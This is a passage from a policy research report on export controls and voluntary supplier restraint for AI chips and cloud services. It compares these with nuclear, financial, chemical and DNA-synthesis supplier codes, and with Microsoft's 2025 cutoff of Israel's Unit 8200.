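The Dutch refusal therefore fully passes the compliance test but only partly passes the supply test. ASML supplied much of the replacement for its own best machine, because the first request did not cover its next-best machines. That omission made the request easier to accept, as leaving out oil had done in 1938. China still makes fewer advanced chips, at a higher cost, than it could with EUV. Local suppliers' share of China's market for chip-making tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, so if anything, its policy has moved away from what Washington wanted.

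### The Dutch refusal of 2026

The United States has since asked for more. In 2024 Biden administration officials urged the Dutch government to make companies stop servicing some machines already sold to China, Fortune reported. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China. Allies would have eight months to adopt matching rules, and the United States would then impose its own rules on foreign toolmakers.

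This time the Dutch government refused. In November 2026 it rejected the bill and said it preferred to decide on licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said that if Congress passed the bill, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them.

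Congress seems unmoved. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, its leaders cleared the MATCH Act in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Their one concession was to require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning such work outright.

Higher stakes explain much of the change since 2019. That year, the Dutch government privately gave up one $150 million sale while ASML's other Chinese business grew. Now the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and a public ultimatum makes it embarrassing for a minister to give way. A credible threat may work where persuasion fails, but it also turns a request that an ally might have partly granted into a dispute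 about sovereignty.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Countries that host data centres or re-export chips are in a weaker position than the Netherlands, which makes EUV machines that the United States cannot. Washington can decide how many American AI chips a country like Malaysia receives. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but governments had seen how easily Washington could limit their supply.

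On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The US government had already complained about transshipment through Malaysia. It could also threaten to limit Malaysia's own supply, since reports a week earlier said it might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). The inducement was continued access to chips for Malaysia's fast-growing data centre industry.

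Malaysia's rule is narrower in some ways than the announcement suggested. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that it rests on an existing power over unlisted goods that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a company has to submit an assessment form only if its chips are powerful enough and may be going to a restricted use, and officials then decide whether it needs a permit. The rule is also broader than the announcement suggested, because it applies to advanced chips from any country, not just American ones.

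Public trade figures do not show whether the rule has worked, because the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade covers 2024 and 2025 together, and the rule began in the middle of that period. The rule also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented to Chinese companies. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses those.

### Singapore's investigations

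Singapore came under suspicion because a large share of Nvidia's revenue, at one point 22%, was billed there. In February 2025, Singapore's government told parliament that chips delivered to the country accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of the other revenue billed to Singapore came from orders that companies placed through their Singapore offices for delivery elsewhere. The government's figure covers only where Nvidia first sent the chips, so it doesn't show where they ended up.

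Singapore's government also said it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but expected companies in Singapore to take account of them. It used its ordinary criminal law rather than adopting a permit rule like Malaysia's. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers were worth about $390 million and may have contained Nvidia chips. They had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the authorities were trying to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination.

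A fraud charge lets Singapore punish diversion without enforcing American law. But it applies only if somebody lied, so a trader who openly sold chips to a Chinese buyer would not have committed fraud.

American pressure was public by then. In January 2025, two senior members of the House of Representatives had proposed strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they acted against transshipment. Singapore also had its own reasons to act, since its economy depends on a reputation for clean trade. It had recently acted against companies that supplied Myanmar's military, though the United States had made no comparable threat in that case. Eastland reported in December 2026 that another Singapore-based company had been under investigation for violations of US export controls.

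### The Emirates and G42

The UAE made the most explicit bargain. Its main AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. From 2023, exporters needed a US licence to send G42 advanced chips. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In early 2024, its investment fund sold its holdings in China.

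G42's reward came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. They signed a security agreement, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments, under which G42 would protect the technology and control who used it. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus there. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres in the country.

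American officials released the chips much more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of its reported annual share, and attached security and reporting conditions. Under separate licences, Microsoft could ship more chips to its own Emirati data centres, with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Slow approval helps the United States enforce the assurances, because G42 has a reason to keep its promises while it waits for the next delivery.

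The bargain was still in place in late 2026. The two governments held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI in April, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). But G42's assurances are more a set of commercial conditions than voluntary restraint. The Carnegie Endowment also noted in March that the UAE was still working with China on AI.

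### Persuasion, inducements and threats

| Request to | Persuasion | Inducement | Threat of US controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, 2018–2019 | Repeated talks, an intelligence report | None known | Weak, because US rules did not cover the machine |
| Netherlands and Japan, 2022–2023 | Talks on military uses of chips | None known | Possible extension of US rules to foreign machines |
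| Netherlands, 2026 | Appeals to shared security | None known | Explicit, in the MATCH Act |
| Malaysia, 2025 | Complaints about transshipment | Continued chip supply | Reported plan for export limits |
| Singapore, 2025 | Complaints about transshipment | Continued chip supply | Proposal in Congress for strict licensing |
| UAE, from 2023 | Warnings about G42's Chinese ties | Advanced chips, American investment | Licences already compulsory |

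For countries that import American chips, inducements and threats are hard to tell apart, because American officials can reward a country by granting a licence or penalise it by delaying one. Only the first Dutch case comes close to showing what persuasion can achieve without inducements or threats, but it involved just one machine and a US ally.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its declaration on 12 December. The UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands signed in June, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) records 25 signatories by August.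 Taiwan takes part but has not signed, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

The Australian government's text of *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) contains no request to withhold anything. Most of it is about securing supply through investment, trusted suppliers and less dependence on any one source. The signatories also promise to try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack of technological advancements" in AI. The closest they come to restraint is one sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" that protect sensitive technologies, which would give a country with no such policy nothing to enforce.

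A stronger version of the text, in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, has the signatories coordinating enforcement against "countries or entities of concern", a phrase missing from the Australian text. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that the aim was to strengthen supply among members, not to penalise non-members such as China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Members also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

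On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which comes closer to a call for restraint. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and define these partly as goods that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage. They also mention technologies whose misuse could threaten national security, and a broad reading of this might cover a reckless AI developer. But they do not name any hostile actor or promise to refuse anything in particular. They agreed to set up working groups and discussed what these could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

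Neither the Netherlands, which hosts ASML, nor Taiwan, which hosts TSMC, signed the San Francisco text. The Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act the same month, less than half a year after joining Pax Silica. It evidently did not think that membership obliged it to follow American export policy.

### China as a supplier

China has joined neither declaration, although Alibaba and Huawei rent out computing power abroad and Huawei has offered its AI chips to foreign buyers. No government appears to have publicly asked China to keep chips or cloud services from a particular developer or country.

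China's general position is unfriendly to calls for supplier restraint. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. It was objecting to American export controls, but the same objection would cover a coalition of suppliers that refused to supply a country's developers.

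The United States has tried to limit Huawei's exports by warning buyers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. China's government threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning. The same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Malaysia could not easily risk its supply of Nvidia chips for so few Huawei chips.

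China has also withheld supplies for its own ends, by law and usually in retaliation. It imposed controls on gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. It later restricted rare earths and battery materials, but has suspended those controls until 10 January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. Under decrees China issued in 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract to obey another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, IO+ reports. ASML could therefore face punishment in China for obeying the MATCH Act and in the United States for ignoring it. A company that dropped a Chinese customer because of a non-binding call might face the same Chinese penalties, and would find it harder to argue that it had no choice.

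If the Chinese government agreed to a call for restraint, it could probably make its companies comply quickly, as it did when it stopped them from importing the H200. But it would need a reason to agree, and so far the United States has mostly asked other countries to limit supply to China rather than asking China to limit its own supply as well.

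## Do non-binding codes among suppliers hold?

Some non-binding codes hold, mainly where national law or a regulator backs them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines are not binding under international law, largely shut India out of nuclear trade until 2008, when its members agreed to let it trade again. Countries receive less foreign money after the Financial Action Task Force lists them as having weak rules against money laundering. By contrast, American chemical companies that adopted their industry's environmental code did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Companies that make DNA to order have agreed to check for dangerous sequences, but about a fifth of orders probably go unchecked.

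| Code | Members | Rule | Monitoring | Penalty | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 governments | Sell nuclear goods only to countries that accept full inspections | Members report some refused sales to one another | None for governments, national law for exporters | No statistical estimate |
| Financial Action Task Force | About 40, mostly governments | Keep effective rules against money laundering | Regular evaluations of each country | Public listing | Capital inflows fall by 1.3–7.6% of quarterly GDP |
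| Responsible Care | More than 250 US companies | Follow codes on pollution and safety | Self-assessment, plus outside audits since 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | No gain on pollution, mixed results on accidents |
| Gene synthesis consortium | Companies with about 80% of the market | Screen orders and customers | Companies keep records | None in law | About one order in five unscreened |

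### How the nuclear suppliers' code works

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then tried to get the main suppliers to agree on common limits on nuclear exports. French diplomats objected that restricting sales to unstable countries was "dangerous ground", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. France joined after Kissinger gave it assurances, partly because it was also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons.

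A nuclear supplier that insisted on strict conditions could lose the sale to a less careful one. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2012), the group's own account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the aim as keeping normal commercial competition from helping nuclear weapons spread. Members published their first guidelines in 1978 but let the group lie idle until 1991. They revived it after learning that Iraq had bought industrial goods the guidelines did not cover and used them to make its own nuclear equipment.

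In 1992 the members agreed on three changes:

- They would sell reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear goods to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. Inspectors call this "full-scope safeguards".
- They would also control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.
- A member that refused to license a dual-use export would notify the others, who would consult it before approving the same sale.

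The third change reduces the risk that other members will supply what one member withholds. If Germany turned down an order for special pumps, for example, the French government would have to consult the German government before a French company could take the order. France could still approve the sale, but it would have to defend its decision to Germany.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines constrain companies much more than the governments that wrote them. The group states that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that members commit to applying them through national legislation. In the United States, the Departments of Energy and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission apply them, according to the Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. An American company that exports a controlled pump without a licence therefore breaks American law, while a government that licenses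 a sale against the guidelines faces only complaints, because the guidelines are not law and the group takes no decisions on licences.

### Resolution 1172 and the exemption for India

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1172* (1998), which called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. The resolution only "encourages" all states to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" the two countries' weapons programmes, which is even weaker wording than the "calls upon" of the 1963 resolution on South Africa.

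The Council set up no committee to watch the trade, and both countries went on building weapons and missiles. Later in June, Russia agreed to build two power reactors in India, relying on a 1988 agreement that predated the suppliers' rule on full inspections. A civilian reactor under inspection does not clearly assist a weapons programme, so Russia could say it was respecting the resolution. But imported fuel can free a country's own uranium for weapons, and on that reading the resolution's phrase "in any way" would cover the fuel too.

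The United States had led the effort to isolate India. It stopped nuclear exports to India a few years after the 1974 test and worked to persuade others to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In July 2005 President George W. Bush reversed this policy and promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation. This required an exemption from the suppliers' group, which works by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked it.

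The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver on 6 September 2008. The peace organisation WILPF condemned what it called American strong-arm pressure on six governments that had openly opposed the deal. In the *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008), members declared that they wanted the widest possible implementation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which India has never signed.

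In return, India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, allow IAEA inspections of the civilian plants, and match the group's export controls (NonproArchive, *India NSG Exemption*, 2008). It also promised not to pass on the technologies for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs. The exemption does not directly mention future nuclear tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008), so members did not agree in advance to stop trading if India tested again.

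The long restriction gave suppliers something to bargain with, though it did not make India give up its weapons. India very likely admitted inspectors to more of its plants because it wanted foreign fuel and reactors. But the bargain also weakened the rule, in force for 16 years, that a country buying reactors had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. A country with powerful friends could now buy reactors and keep its military sites closed.

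### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004, which made it subject to the same rule. Pakistan does not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites, but in February 2010 the two governments signed an agreement to finance two more reactors at Chashma, in Punjab province, where China had already agreed to supply two.

Outsiders had trouble confirming the deal. A researcher from the Carnegie Endowment had heard only rumours and unconfirmed claims by Pakistani officials until he saw the new reactors on a list of projects at a Chinese industry exhibition. Members notify each other when they refuse to export dual-use goods, but these notices would not have helped because China had not refused an export.

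The Washington Times (2010) reported that the US government believed the sale needed an exemption from all 46 members. China did not ask for one and instead presented the new reactors as part of a commitment it had made before becoming a member, which it said still applied. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces this claim to a 1985 accord. NDTV, reporting a study by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, traces it to a contract negotiated in 2003. The study objects that other members had understood the 2003 exception to cover only the first two reactors.

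China defended its sale of two reactors to Pakistan by pointing to an earlier agreement, much as France had defended its arms sales to South Africa by pointing to contracts it had already signed. This argument is hard to defeat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has no court and acts by consensus, so China could have blocked any collective finding against it. Chinese companies completed both reactors and then built two larger ones near Karachi.

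The rule may still have influenced China's conduct. The reactors it sold to Pakistan are under IAEA inspection, although Pakistan's military sites are not, and China made an effort to argue that it was keeping the rule. The American exemption for India had made China's position easier to defend politically. In both cases, a major power had strategic reasons to help a partner. The United States changed the rule, China reinterpreted it, and smaller suppliers could not stop the trade in either case.

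### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. Its evaluators examine each country's laws and how well those laws work. Three times a year, it updates a public "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a public "black list" of countries that are not cooperating.

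The FATF calls on other governments to apply extra checks and countermeasures to a blacklisted country. Grey-listing does not formally restrict transactions, so any effect on the flow of money would have to come from the decisions of banks and investors.

Suppose a company in a grey-listed country is waiting for payment from a German customer. Its local bank probably has no branch in Germany, so the money passes through a *correspondent bank*, a large international bank that handles payments for smaller ones. The correspondent's regulators can fine it for letting dirty money through. After the listing, it may rate all payments to that country as riskier and need more staff to ask more questions about each one. If the fees no longer cover the cost, it closes the local bank's account. Bankers call this "de-risking". Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to which countries to avoid.

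A bank often saves money by leaving a listed country, whereas the first compute supplier to refuse a developer loses revenue. Banks also have less reason than compute suppliers to take on the customers a competitor drops, since they have read the same list and answer to regulators with the same concerns.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, estimated the effect for 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones, from 2000 to 2017. Their basic equation is

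capital flow = α × grey-listed + effect of other factors + country effect + error

Here α is the change that comes with being on the list. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between, say, Panama and Nepal. Dozens of other factors also move capital, including American interest rates, economic growth and credit ratings, and including all of them makes the estimate imprecise. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that penalises large coefficients and so drops variables that add little.

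The study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These are separate estimates, so they do not add up to the total. The part of the national accounts that captures unrecorded flows rose slightly, but far too little for a shift into informal channels to explain the drop.

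Earlier research had found much smaller effects. One study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect, and a study of 126 countries found no consistent effect on bank inflows. A third study used SWIFT records of payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) also find that inflows fall, but by a different amount than Kida and Paetzold found. They estimate a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the FATF published each decision, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points.

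In a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the older estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion and the newer one a loss of $325–650 million. Part of the gap arises because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, after allowing for banks that had already pulled back during the evaluation. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on, and it is still large given that the list doesn't forbid anything.

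A country that leaves the list recovers only 40–70% of the lost inflows. A correspondent bank that has closed an account must pay to check its former customer again, and may decide that the business is not worth it. A voluntary restraint that relies on companies' caution may therefore be hard to lift once the target has met the demands that prompted it.

Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that none of this shows that the lists reduce money laundering. They cite research arguing that listing traps poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments satisfy the evaluators without changing much. The FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether a country's rules work in practice.

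### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one hurt them all. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices.

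The practices described what companies should do but set no results for them to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the code.

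King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, for about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

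so that a large plant making a dirty product did not look bad merely for being large and making that product.

Companies with worse relative emissions were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each plant's or company's fixed characteristics. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the code.

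Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which corrected statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The results for pollution and accidents may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A company would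 then already want to prevent accidents, and shared safety advice would help it do so.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have addressed the most obvious criticism. Two studies compared members' plants with others from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

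A likely reason is that the auditors check management systems rather than results. According to *Management System Certification*, by the American Chemistry Council (the association's new name), companies must renew their certificates every three years, and audits confirm that they have a management system to drive improvement. An auditor can certify that a company has goals, procedures and trained staff even if its emissions are rising.

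The code did help the companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. The industry had wanted to protect its reputation, and apparently it could do that without polluting less than it otherwise would have.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. A malicious customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus or bacterium, so in 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. These companies made 80% of all synthetic genes at the time, according to the trade magazine GEN.

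The consortium's members compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. The same page describes University of California guidance that tells its researchers to buy only from companies that meet the consortium's criteria or an equivalent standard. Large buyers can thus give suppliers outside the consortium a commercial reason to start screening.

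NTI, an American security organisation, estimates that the consortium still has about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. The share of dangerous orders that goes unscreened could be higher, because a buyer who expects a refusal can look for a company outside the consortium. Nuclear suppliers deal with this problem partly by telling one another about refusals. American gene companies had no codified way even to alert officials, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024).

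Researchers have also tested the software that companies use for screening. They found gaps and told the developers, whose improved tools then flagged about 97% of the problematic sequences, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. This is encouraging evidence that the industry will fix specific faults once someone points them out. It is weaker evidence that companies comply, because good software does not help if a company does not use it or if employees ignore its warnings.

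Members seem to lose little business by screening orders. AEI, an American think tank, notes that the American companies that lead in safety also have the largest market shares. Nearly all their customers are legitimate, so a company that refuses dangerous orders gives up very few sales. A chip maker that refused a large AI developer, by contrast, could lose billions of dollars.

Binding rules have been slow to arrive. In February 2026, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* still described screening as something many major companies do voluntarily, and argued for one standard for everyone. In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. According to NTI, no national government legally requires screening.

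### Why some codes hold

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Responsible Care, later named three features that effective industry codes share in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The chemical industry had forums from the start and added impartial checks in 2005, but the studies of certification still found no measurable gain. This suggests that the outside threat matters most, or that checks help only when they measure results.

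The American nuclear power industry offers a better model. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The companies' experts could identify badly run plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close them. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and considered the institute highly successful.

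The other codes fit this pattern fairly well. Banks respond to a grey-listing because their regulators can punish them, and nuclear exporters follow the suppliers' guidelines because customs officers and prosecutors enforce them at home. The pattern also explains why the nuclear code is weakest against the United States and China, since no regulator can punish either government. But four cases are too few to prove this, and nobody can observe how much nuclear trade there would have been without the suppliers' group.

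The wording of a rule also affects how easily others can spot a breach. The IAEA can say whether a country accepts inspections of all its nuclear sites, so everyone could see that the sales to Pakistan needed a special excuse. Nobody could say that a chemical company needed one for slow progress on "ongoing reduction". The AI companies' 2024 commitments are closer to the chemical code, because each company sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

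Governments of countries that host AI suppliers could copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group more easily than the suppliers could. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could agree to license advanced chips and chip-making machines only for buyers that pass a specified outside audit, and to notify one another of refusals. If competing chip makers exchanged the same notices about customers, they could break antitrust law. The governments would need new powers over domestic sales. If they worked by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, they could not act against an American developer unless the US government agreed.

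## When have technology companies cut off a customer without being ordered to?

Technology companies have mostly cut off customers after a public scandal about the customer, often with evidence gathered by outsiders. Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 after journalists reported mass surveillance of Palestinians, and the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler within days of the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but Parler found another host. Drug makers came closer to a complete refusal when they stopped supplying American prisons with drugs for executions, but several states found substitutes. None of these suppliers acted because a customer was building a dangerous AI model.

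### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 gathers electronic intelligence for the Israeli army. In 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit set up a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. +972's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, was based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

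Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military, and announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no breach of its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It warned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the military did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why it missed the recordings, which the journalists traced to Microsoft's own data centres. A likelier reason is that Microsoft does not read what its customers store. Its Israeli office may also have known more than headquarters did. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the office's head left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether local managers had been open about the military's use of Azure.

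Staff and investors had been pressing the company for months. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025, and in July 60 investors with a combined $80 million of shares demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. The protests grew after the August report. Police arrested 20 people at Microsoft's headquarters on 20 August, and a week later protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, according to GeekWire.

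On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations. The investigators studied Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the military's files. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including its claims about storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

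Microsoft's business records were enough to justify a decision once journalists had told the company what to look for, which suggests that a cloud company could act against a customer without reading its data. But Microsoft did not find the problem by itself, as IPJC (2026) pointed out in a shareholder proposal, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the review never established what the stored files contained.

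### What Microsoft withheld, and where the data went

Microsoft cut off particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued to sell the defence ministry software, other Azure services and AI tools such as translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. It also kept helping to protect Israel against cyberattacks. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, which wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, called the decision "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win".

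Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. It appears to have transferred up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The controversy that led Microsoft to act also gave its customer several weeks to prepare.

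Analysts quoted in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected the change of provider to make the unit's analysis temporarily less efficient, but not to paralyse it. Globes estimated that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Those two companies had won a large government cloud contract in 2021, and their agreements are believed to make it hard for them to cancel service unilaterally. If so, a customer that fears being cut off can choose a supplier that has agreed to strict limits on its ability to do so.

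The refusal cost Microsoft little relative to its revenue. In 2023 it had estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even at the top of that range, the yearly income would be less than 0.1% of Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Microsoft may lose more through other Israeli customers, since Globes expected the defence ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale.

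Investors kept pressing Microsoft. In December 2025 a proposal for a report on its human rights checks failed with 26% of the votes, according to the company. Microsoft has since promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. The reporting channel could matter more for AI, because employees may hear about a customer's plans long before journalists do.

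### Amazon and Parler

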